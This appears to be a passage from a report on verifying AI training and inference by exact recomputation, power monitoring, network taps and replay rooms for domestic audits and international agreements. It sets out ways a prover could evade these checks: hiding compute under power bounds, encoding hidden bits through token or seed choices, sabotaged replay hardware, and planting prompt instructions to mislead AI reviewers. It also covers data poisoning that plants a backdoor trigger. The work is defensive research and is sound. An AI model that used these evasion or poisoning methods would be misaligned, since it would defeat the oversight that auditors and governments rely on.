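A different model can give the same answer by chance, especially if the answer is short. Solberg's integer version of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model chose the same next token as the original at 86.3% of positions. If positions were independent, the integer version would reproduce a ten-token answer about 23% of the time (0.863¹⁰), but a 100-token answer only about four times in ten million. These figures are a rough guide, because positions are not independent and easy passages match more often. An auditor can avoid the problem by checking long answers or hashes of the model's internal numbers.

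It does not always matter whether a matching result came from the claimed computation. A customer who receives exactly the text that the full model would have produced has lost nothing, even if the provider produced it more cheaply. Similarly, if every step of a training record replays correctly, the released weights are the ones the declared data and recipe produce, however the developer first obtained them.

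How a result was produced matters when the claim is about the hardware, the date or the amount of computing power. Batch-invariant kernels, for instance, give the same result however busy the machine was, so a match doesn't show how busy it was. If an audit accepts results that match only within a tolerance, it is much harder to defend the premise that a matching result came from the claimed computation, as the forged proof-of-learning records showed.

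### The verifier's machine and software

A faulty verifier is more likely to reject a true record than to accept a false one. A random memory error will change the verifier's result, but it will almost never produce the exact bits of a false record. A false record would match only through a more specific fault, such as a checking program that mistakenly compares the prover's file with itself or that somebody has altered to always report success. Such faults are a real concern if the auditor has to run the company's software on the company's computers.

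An auditor can run a simple test by changing a single bit in a genuine record and confirming that the program rejects it. The altered records should look like any others, because a program built to deceive could otherwise recognize the test. Running the check on unrelated machines also helps. Donaghy and colleagues' audit software works on NVIDIA GPUs, Apple chips and ordinary x86 and ARM processors, so a tampered chip of one type would give a different result from the rest. All of these machines run the same library, though, so a second program written by a different team would be a stronger safeguard.

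Even rerunning the declared program on a second machine cannot expose a mistake in the program itself. Suppose a developer's code is meant to remove personal data before training but skips every tenth file because of a bug. The rerun skips the same files, so the results match. Recomputation confirms what the code did, but someone still has to read the code to check whether it did what the developer said.

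If false alarms are frequent, auditors may get used to excusing mismatches as technical faults. A dishonest prover can then rely on the same excuse, and the threat of detection deters cheating much less.

### Undeclared computation and power measurement

A rerun of a declared job can match the original exactly even if a hidden job ran alongside it. Checking more records would not reveal the hidden job, because it has none. This matters for rules about total computation, such as the US government's Executive Order 14110, which temporarily required developers to report models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. A rerun can confirm how many operations the declared run needed, but it cannot rule out further training elsewhere. Aguirre and Millet warned that competition gives developers many reasons to under-report how much training went into a model.

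Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, studied whether an electricity meter could reveal hidden work. Every operation uses energy, and a meter on the power supply does not depend on any chip or software that the prover controls. But some operations use much more energy than others. On an A100, the energy per operation varied about 25-fold across number formats, and twofold even within one 16-bit format. The same reading can therefore fit a small number of high-energy operations or a larger number of low-energy ones.

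The study calculates β, the largest amount of hidden work that a power reading cannot rule out. It expresses β as a fraction of the work that the machine could do at its published peak speed in the declared number format. Let h be the fraction of this capacity that the declared work uses. For declared work in 16-bit numbers and hidden work in 8-bit numbers, the measurements give approximately

β(h) = min(2.14h + 0.26, 2(1 − h)).

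The first expression is the limit from energy. It rises with h because more declared work means more uncertainty about how much energy that work should have used. The second is the limit from time. The hidden work must fit in the remaining capacity, and the factor of two reflects an A100's peak speed, which is twice as high for 8-bit numbers as for 16-bit numbers. The two limits meet at h = 0.42, where β reaches its maximum of 1.16. In this worst case, the meter cannot rule out more hidden work than the machine could do in total with 16-bit numbers.

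Ordinary training may well be close to this worst case. The formula counts the gap between a machine's actual speed and its peak speed as spare capacity, and in Gensyn's comparison PyTorch reached only 40.5% of peak on eight GPUs.

The 1.16 is an upper bound because it assumes that every uncertain quantity takes the value that suits the prover best, which may be impossible in practice. In experiments, Kimpson and colleagues hid work equal to 0.41 of the machine's capacity while staying within the energy that an honest run could have used. The true worst case for this machine is therefore between 0.41 and 1.16.

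The bound falls if the verifier knows more. Each row of the table adds a condition to the ones above it.

| What the verifier knows or assumes | Upper bound on hidden work, as a share of capacity |
|---|---|
| Power reading and number format of the declared work | 1.16 |
| Energy use of the declared work, measured by rerunning it, and the chip's clock speed | 0.34 |
| Hidden work resembles one of two language-model computations that the researchers measured | 0.071 |
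| The chip was active throughout, which narrows the range for its background power | 0.059 |

Rerunning the declared work helps because it shows the verifier how much energy that work should need. But the bound of 0.34 assumes that the verifier knows the prover's clock speed, and no method of observing the clock is ready for use. Without the clock speed, the bound stays at about 1. The 0.34 figure also assumes that the verifier's chips use almost the same energy per operation as the prover's. If energy per operation differed by an amount that might be typical of chips from different makers, the bound would be about 0.54.

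All these numbers come from individual A100s, with energy readings from the chip's own counter instead of an external meter. In a data centre, cooling and power equipment would add uncertainty, and Kimpson and colleagues give no bound for many chips together. If the lowest figure did hold at that scale, an operator with 10,000 GPUs could still hide the work of 590.

Power readings and recomputation complement each other. The calculation of β assumes that the declared work ran, and recomputation can confirm this where a power meter cannot. Recomputation gives a minimum for the work done, and the power reading gives a maximum, although so far a loose one. Monitoring a cluster's network traffic can provide separate evidence of undeclared jobs.

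### Harmful data in an honest record

All five premises can hold for a dangerous model. Suppose a developer's declared data include the 250 poisoned documents that Souly and colleagues found sufficient to plant a trigger phrase. If the developer commits to the data, trains on them as described and lets auditors replay every step, the record will be completely accurate even though the model has a backdoor.

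Somebody has to examine the data to find the documents. In a set the size of Open-1B's, 250 documents of 1,680 tokens each would make up about one token in a million. Replay does not help find them, but it makes finding them more useful, because the developer cannot later deny having used them and the record shows which training steps included them. An investigator with enough computing power could also train a copy without them and see whether the backdoor disappears.

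### Claims that something did not happen

In November 2026, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, announced that the company was delaying the training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, reported that no specific incident prompted the decision. The delay applies to pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from a very large body of text, which will start in January instead of November.

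No rerun can confirm this claim, because it has no program, input or output. It concerns every computer that Anthropic could have used during those weeks. Replaying all of the company's declared jobs would show that the company described them accurately, but it would not rule out an undeclared pretraining run.

In the comments on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), one reader asked how outsiders could distinguish a real pause from a normal cycle, in which a company finishes pretraining some models and spends the next weeks refining them. Another replied that an employee would probably expose a deception, since Amodei had made the statement so publicly. That argument is reasonable, but it relies on people rather than a technical check.

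The claim also needs a precise meaning. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, points out that the company's research continues during the delay, and estimates that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Small pretraining experiments use the same kinds of computation as a full run, so an auditor would need an agreed size above which a job counts as pretraining.

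A random number issued in January could show that the run Anthropic eventually declares did not begin in November, but it could not rule out another, undeclared run. A power meter would help little, because a company that pauses pretraining can use the same chips to serve customers, so they would still draw power. Kimpson and colleagues' formula allows for hidden work using up to 26% of an A100's capacity even when its owner declares it idle.

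The best available evidence would probably come from people inside the company who can see job schedules and talk to staff. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) says Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, outside experts with roughly the same access as employees, and proposes a law requiring every leading AI company to admit them. These evaluators could still miss a secret project, but they would not depend only on records the company chose to hand over.

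### What auditors can demand

Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX have agreed to hire external safety auditors by 31 December 2026. The agreement is nonbinding, according to a Semafor report quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026). Auditors therefore have no legal right under it to a company's records and will have only the access the company agrees to.

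The European Union's AI Act requires developers to document how they trained a model, including how much computing power they used. Aguirre and Millet objected in 2024 that such rules relied on the developer's word, because no technical method could prove that the documents were accurate.

In the United States, three bills would create stronger rights, but none had become law by early December 2026. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, *The strongest AI bills yet*, 2026). The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside companies to test models before the companies deploy them, even internally. The MONITOR Act would require approval before release, while the FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. Both would rely on independent verification organizations.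 An earlier version of the FRONTIER Act, introduced in July, also included independent audits, with requirements that varied by developer size (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026).

Replaying a model's training requires the data, code, saved checkpoints and hashes from the run, so a right to test the finished model by sending it questions would not be enough. If the developer did not save these records during training, no later order can produce them. A law meant to make recomputation possible would have to require developers to keep them from the first training step. Timing is already a weakness of the SAFE AI Act because, as Hashim and colleagues note, most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months.

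Embedded evaluators might get access to such records sooner if the companies already keep them. The claim determines which records they should ask for.

| Claim | How far recomputation can check it | What else the auditor needs |
|---|---|---|
| This model, with these settings, gives this answer | Fully, if the rerun is exact | A sound machine and checking program |
| These starting weights, data and recipe give these final weights | Fully, if auditors replay every step; a sample can miss a single altered step | Checkpoints, data and code from the run |
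| Customers get the full model, not a compressed one | Well, because bulk substitution shows up in a random sample | Early commitments, and receipts or test purchases |
| The model learned only from the declared data | Only if the record goes back to reproducible starting weights | The origin of any text that other models wrote |
| Training used no more than a stated amount of computing power | Partly; it confirms what the declared run required | Evidence about undeclared work |
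| The training data are harmless | Not at all, though it confirms which data to examine | A search of the data and tests of the model |
| No hidden job ran beside the declared one | Not at all | Power and network monitoring, and inspections |
| The company did not pretrain a model during a certain period | Not at all | An agreed definition of pretraining, inside access and protection for whistleblowers |

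## Recomputation in an international agreement

Rival governments that agree to limit AI development cannot order each other to keep records, search each other's offices or fine each other, as each could when auditing a company at home. Each has to assume that the other's chips may contain hidden functions and that the other's inspectors would copy model weights if they could. False accusations are also more dangerous than in a domestic audit, where a company can appeal against a fine, because a state that believes its rival is cheating may abandon the agreement.

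### Snapshots, transcripts and inspected chips

In 2023, Yonadav Shavit of Harvard University published *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, an early plan for detecting forbidden training runs above an agreed size. The plan uses records from the chips, records from the developer and a register of who owns each chip.

On each AI chip, the firmware (the built-in software that controls it) would pause the work at random moments, save a copy of the weights in the chip's memory and record their hash. If the moments were predictable, a developer could load other weights just before each one. Developers spread a large model over many chips, so each copy would contain only a fragment of the model. Even a fragment has millions or billions of numbers, which a different training run would be extremely unlikely to produce.

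The developer would keep a transcript of every training run, with the settings, the data in order and regular checkpoints. Governments would track chips from the few factories that can make them to their owners. Inspectors would then choose chips at random, read their logs and look for signs of tampering. For each hash of model weights that inspectors found on a chip, the developer would have to produce a transcript that led to those weights, and a jointly guarded computer would replay short stretches of the transcript.

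Shavit estimated that 232,000 chip inspections a year across ten million chips would give a 90% chance of catching a training run of 10²⁵ operations within 30 days of its end. If each inspector checked 1,000 chips a year, this would take about 232 people. The International Atomic Energy Agency had 280 active inspectors in 2021.

The plan replays only short stretches because Shavit considered a complete rerun unworkable. A rerun would expose the developer's secrets and need as much computing power as the original run. Hardware noise would make the two runs drift apart, and a developer might forge a different transcript that led to the same weights. Open-1B has since weakened the objection about noise, at least for small models. Exact replay also makes forgery harder, but a complete rerun would still expose secrets and need just as much computing power.

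The firmware is the weakest part of the plan when the parties are rival states. The chip's maker has to approve it, and Shavit acknowledged that a maker could help its own government by leaving a way to switch off the logging. Many chips already in use also lacked the necessary security features. Other chips would have to stay outside the system because firmware cannot reliably distinguish AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate modelling.

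### Chips that the other side cannot trust

Cankaya's working draft proposes collecting the evidence outside the AI chips, so that verification can cover hardware already in use. It assumes that each side consists of a government and all its companies working together, with the best hackers in the world. It also assumes that either side may cheat, but only if it expects not to be caught.

Under these assumptions, neither side can prove to the other that a complex chip is harmless. Researchers have hidden a malicious change in a chip by altering the chemical treatment of its silicon, without adding any circuits. Such a change is nearly impossible to find even with an electron microscope. According to Cankaya, nuclear arms-control researchers spent three decades trying to build electronics that both sides could trust, and succeeded only with extremely simple chips. *Verification for International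 AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues) adds that any method that could check the whole structure of an advanced chip would probably destroy it.

Cankaya therefore proposes that each side rely on its own processors and that the results be compared. The only parts both sides must trust are simple optical components, which either side can examine in a laboratory. A fibre splitter, for instance, joins strands of glass so that the same light reaches two receivers. A one-way link can have a laser at one end and only a light detector at the other.

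### One request, from the cable to the verdict

Suppose a user sends a question to a language model that runs on a few hundred AI chips in the prover's country. The chips sit inside a guarded perimeter, and every cable that crosses it passes through a network tap, a device that copies the traffic.

The tap receives the question in a stream of bytes that also contains file transfers, engineers' logins and other users' requests. It hashes the stream in small groups of packets, without distinguishing the question from the other traffic. The hashes go abroad to the verifier. The prover keeps the data and a list of which hashes belong to which request.

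The verifier supplies the tap, so the prover needs assurance that only hashes leave the building. A splitter gives the prover a copy of everything the tap sends, and the prover compares this with hashes of its own copy of the traffic. A tap built to leak information might still hide a message in the brightness or timing of its light pulses. The prover's equipment removes such signals by converting the light to electricity and back, then sending it on at times the prover chooses. Another splitter returns a copy of the forwarded signal to the tap, so that the verifier can detect any alteration by the prover. Both sides record when the hashes arrive. The tap does not timestamp them, because the last digits of a timestamp could also carry a message.

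Months later, the verifier may choose the hashes that contain this question and its answer. The challenge travels over a one-way link into an isolated room at the prover's data centre. The room contains at least three small computer clusters, one trusted by each side and one by a third party, with different hardware and software. The check has five steps:

1. The prover supplies the data behind the hashes and the settings of the original computation.
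2. Each cluster checks the data against the hashes and reassembles the question and answer.
3. Each cluster reruns the model.
4. Each cluster checks whether the agreement allows this model and this use of it.
5. The clusters compare their verdicts, and the room releases a result only if they all agree.

Both sides receive the same short result. If the check finds nothing wrong, the result may consist only of the hashes that the verifier chose. Otherwise, it can identify the suspicious data by its hashes without revealing the contents. Arms-control researchers used a similar approach in CIVET, a system that analyzes radiation from a nuclear warhead and shows inspectors only a "go" or "no-go" result.

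Exact replay can confirm that an approved model wrote an answer, but not whether the answer served a forbidden purpose, such as a covert influence campaign, which the verdict also has to cover. Cankaya considers this kind of misuse the hardest violation to detect, and suggests that AI systems inside the room could read the records. A prover might try to mislead these systems with instructions hidden in the text.

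### Two uses of determinism

Determinism helps the verifier account for every bit that leaves the monitored machines. If the declared inputs fully determine the answer, a prover cannot alter the answer to carry a hidden message without risking a mismatch. Tolerating small mismatches would leave room for such a message. If 2% of positions allow a choice between two tokens, in line with Rinberg and colleagues' results, an answer of 600 tokens can carry about 12 bits. Over a million answers a day, that is 1.5 megabytes, enough for the text of two or three novels. An undeclared job could use that capacity to send out its results.

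Exact replay does not close this channel if the prover can choose the inputs freely. For example, the prover could generate 1,024 answers, each with a different random seed, and send the one that encodes a particular 10-bit message. That answer would replay perfectly. The rules should therefore require each seed to be derived from a number the prover cannot choose.

Network software can also make packet hashes differ when the model's output is identical. The operating system splits data into packets partly according to timing, so a server may send the same answer in different packets on different days. The prover can deal with this by storing the original stream or by using network software that always splits the data the same way.

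Determinism also lets independent machines produce the same result. If the three clusters in the room rounded differently, they could get different results when checking an honest answer, and the room would release no verdict. Each side might then suspect the other's machine. An exact emulator avoids this by imitating the prover's GPU on ordinary processors, which each party can obtain from a supplier it trusts.

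The emulator's slowness is a problem for a room that Cankaya hopes could be as small as three server racks. Cankaya estimates that each party would need 30 or more server processors to check 3,200 ordinary requests a day, so the three parties would need at least 90 in total. Until emulation becomes faster, they may have to check fewer requests or use faster chips that nobody fully trusts.

### Why the replay machine does not receive the answer

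Cankaya proposes a way to use such chips. Each party would connect a small trusted computer to a fast machine that the party does not trust, such as an ordinary GPU server. The small computer sends the declared inputs to the fast machine but withholds the claimed result. When the fast machine returns its own result, the small computer compares it with the claimed one.

A prover might declare an approved model but secretly use another. If a sabotaged GPU doing the recomputation received the claimed result, it could return that result and the false record would pass. Without the claimed result, the GPU has to compute a result itself, and running the approved model would expose the mismatch.

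This precaution conflicts with the shortcut of checking a finished answer in one pass, which gives the answer to the replay machine. The small computer can still withhold the model's recorded internal numbers and compare them with those the replay machine produces. If the prover recorded only text, the replay machine has to generate the answer again from the question.

The inputs must not contain the claimed result in hidden form. The prover supplies some of the settings long after it produced the answer, so it could hide information in any free-text field. A fixed format with a short list of permitted values would leave little room for this. Withholding the result also cannot prevent a sabotaged GPU from returning a wrong result that makes an honest prover look guilty. The other clusters' results would then differ from that GPU's, so the sabotage would lead to an investigation rather than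 a false verdict.

### Secrets inside the replay room

The replay room needs tighter security than the rest of the data centre because verifier-controlled machines there process model weights and customer data, and even a few leaked bits could matter. On the prover's own servers, the aim is to stop the prover from secretly running large jobs and sending out the results. Cankaya considers it realistic to hold hidden signals from those servers, such as radio emissions or power-line fluctuations, below a few thousand bits per second.

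A malicious machine could also leak information by failing on purpose. Cankaya counts one bit for each such failure and proposes an agreed limit on failures. A machine can reveal more by choosing which check to disrupt. If it disrupts exactly one of 1,024 checks, the position of that check conveys 10 bits. Releasing one combined verdict per day would leave fewer positions to choose from, but would also delay news of a violation.

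Harack and colleagues would place the checks in a neutral data centre that the parties build, maintain and guard together. The evidence could come from network equipment, as in Cankaya's design, or from AI chips that support confidential computing, a form of hardware attestation that also hides the data from the machine's operator. The chip-based approach could start sooner because some leading chips already support confidential computing. However, Harack and colleagues note that NVIDIA did not design this feature on its Hopper chips to withstand sophisticated physical attacks.

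A neutral centre puts the guards and equipment in one place, but the prover has to send its secrets off site, at least in encrypted form. A room in every data centre keeps the secrets on site, but each additional room is another place where they could leak. Cankaya prefers on-site rooms and leaves open whether governments would accept fewer, shared ones.

### The cost target and the problem of training

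Cankaya expects governments and companies to accept the added equipment only if it costs less than 10% as much as the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1%. For a data centre with $10 billion of hardware, that is less than $1 billion, and ideally less than $100 million. Shavit similarly argued that developers would comply much more readily if verification added 1% to their running costs rather than 20%.

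The target rules out training software as slow as Open-1B's, and SGLang's deterministic mode would also be hard to justify. Cankaya avoids such slowdowns by letting the prover keep its fast kernels and record its settings.

Inference is relatively easy to monitor because a few hundred chips can handle a request without exchanging data with other chips. The traffic crossing the perimeter around them is mostly text and files, which the taps can hash. Training, however, may occupy a whole data centre, with every chip exchanging numbers with others at each step. To monitor it, the parties can either draw the perimeter around the entire cluster or tap the cables inside it.

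The internal cables carry far more data. One full set of 16-bit gradients for a model with 1.6 trillion parameters takes up 3.2 terabytes, whereas a million words of English text take up about 6 megabytes. Training is also sensitive to delays on these cables, so equipment that filters out hidden signals would slow it. And the numbers are of little use to the verifier without a record of the data and the step that produced them. Cankaya suggests copying the light with passive splitters and hashing only random samples. The engineering company Amodo Design is studying whether this works at the speeds of modern AI networks.

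Drawing the perimeter around the whole cluster avoids the internal cables but makes it easier for the prover to hide work. An undeclared job could run inside for weeks and keep its results there. To erase anything stored in the machines' memory, the verifier could ask the prover to fill it with random data and then test random positions. Cankaya estimates that this would take tens of minutes for the working memory of a group of servers and hours for its disks, with normal work suspended throughout.

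Replay is also harder, because each cluster in the room would have to hold the 16 terabytes of weights and optimizer state for a model of this size. A room that can check thousands of chatbot answers a day may therefore be unable to replay a single step of a frontier training run in reasonable time.

### Chinese accelerators

An agreement between the United States and China would have to cover accelerators from Chinese makers such as Huawei as well as NVIDIA's GPUs. Cankaya's emulator imitates only NVIDIA GPUs. CertiSum produced matching results on AMD and NVIDIA chips, which makes exact replay on Chinese accelerators plausible but does not demonstrate it.

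The methods for recovering a chip's rounding should work on Chinese chips, as they did on AMD's. But a verifier would also need function tables and a catalogue of kernels for each Chinese chip, so each side would probably have to give the other sample chips and software to test. Governments that restrict chip exports or keep chip designs secret may object.

An integer program like Karim's tritify would require less knowledge of the chip, but the prover would have to use it from the start. Another option is to rerun the work on the same type of Chinese chip, without giving the claimed result to whoever reruns it. If exact replay worked for only one country's chips, that country would face stricter checks than its rival, which could make the terms unacceptable.

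### How soon a system could be ready

Harack and colleagues conclude that states cannot verify rules on data-centre computing today but could do so within a few years with a serious effort. They reach this view under pessimistic assumptions, including that developers can train large models across many small data centres with little loss of efficiency. New security features inside AI chips would take several years to reach enough of the world's hardware. Equipment outside the chips might take as little as several months to design, build and install, although they say its cost and difficulty at scale need more research.

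Cankaya requires a design that states could deploy in weeks or months, using parts that already have suppliers. The design would probably need a filter for hidden network signals made as a fixed circuit without software, but nobody has built one yet. Cankaya also lists basic practical questions, such as how to install the taps securely, how to power the replay room without leaking information through the power supply, and where to put the verifier's equipment.

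Research priorities differ across the three proposals. Shavit asked for better protocols to detect forged training transcripts, which was the main gap in 2023. Cankaya wants faster emulation, tests of the network equipment and attempts by outside experts to break it. Harack and colleagues give more priority to inspecting hardware, planning a neutral data centre and finding ways to monitor military computers whose location must stay secret. Work on deterministic arithmetic helps with the first two agendas but does little for the physical security and political acceptance that Harack and colleagues emphasize, which may take longer to achieve.

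### Deciding whether a mismatch is a violation

A mismatch in a rerun does not show whether the prover cheated or something went wrong by accident, which Cankaya calls the attribution problem. Excusing every mismatch would protect cheaters, but if the parties treat every mismatch as a violation, false alarms will soon destroy the agreement. Cankaya cites the mistaken belief that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction as a warning against escalating on ambiguous technical evidence.

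Even very rare accidental faults would cause unexplained mismatches. At 3,200 checks a day, the verifier would make about 1.17 million checks a year. If accidental faults spoiled one record in a million, the verifier would find about one unexplained mismatch a year. If they spoiled one in 100,000, it would find about 12. The parties would need a long trial period to measure the normal rate before a mismatch had any consequences.

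Further reruns can narrow down the cause. If the three clusters produce different results, the fault is probably in the room. If their results match one another but not the record, the investigators can try other batch sizes or GPU models. An exact match under different settings would show that the declaration was wrong, but not whether the error was deliberate. The investigators can also check other answers from the same machine. A memory error in a temporary number would normally affect one answer, whereas an error in the stored weights could affect many answers until the server reloaded them. A cheaper substitute model would also cause many mismatches, but they would usually be much larger.

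Agreement between the three clusters is weaker evidence than it seems, because they must all follow the same description of the prover's chip and kernels to produce identical bits. If that description contains a mistake, all three will contradict an honest record. The investigators should therefore repeat any disputed computation on a real chip of the declared type before they blame the prover.

None of these tests can establish intent, and a careful cheat would choose violations that look like faults. Cankaya proposes that the parties agree in advance on a series of increasingly intrusive steps that must end in a finding of error or malice, but leaves the details to political negotiators. The verifier might first ask for an explanation, then check more records from the same machines, then have approved experts read the disputed data inside the room. In an extreme case, it could demand that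 the prover switch off the cluster during the investigation. Each step gives the verifier better evidence but exposes more of the prover's secrets or takes more of its computing time.

The parties also have to decide who judges whether a mismatch is a violation. A joint commission would give both sides access to the evidence, but it could deadlock in the cases that matter most. An international agency might seem more impartial, but it would take time to build and would lack the intelligence services of the major powers. Harack and colleagues raise the related choice between fully automated checks and a system in which people step in when the automated result is unclear. Some human judgement seems unavoidable, since a mismatch alone isn't enough to identify its cause. Information from employees or intelligence agencies could help distinguish cheating from a memory error, since only cheating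 would involve people who knew about it in advance.

Harack and colleagues also describe a way to give the prover a reason to resolve disputes quickly. The hardware would encrypt a newly trained model with one key from each side, so that the prover could not use it until the checks were complete and the verifier released its key. A prover that had spent billions of dollars on the model would have a strong incentive to explain any mismatch. But the verifier could raise weak objections to delay a rival's best model. A deadline for releasing the key would limit such delays, although a prover that had cheated could then try to prolong the investigation until the deadline passed.
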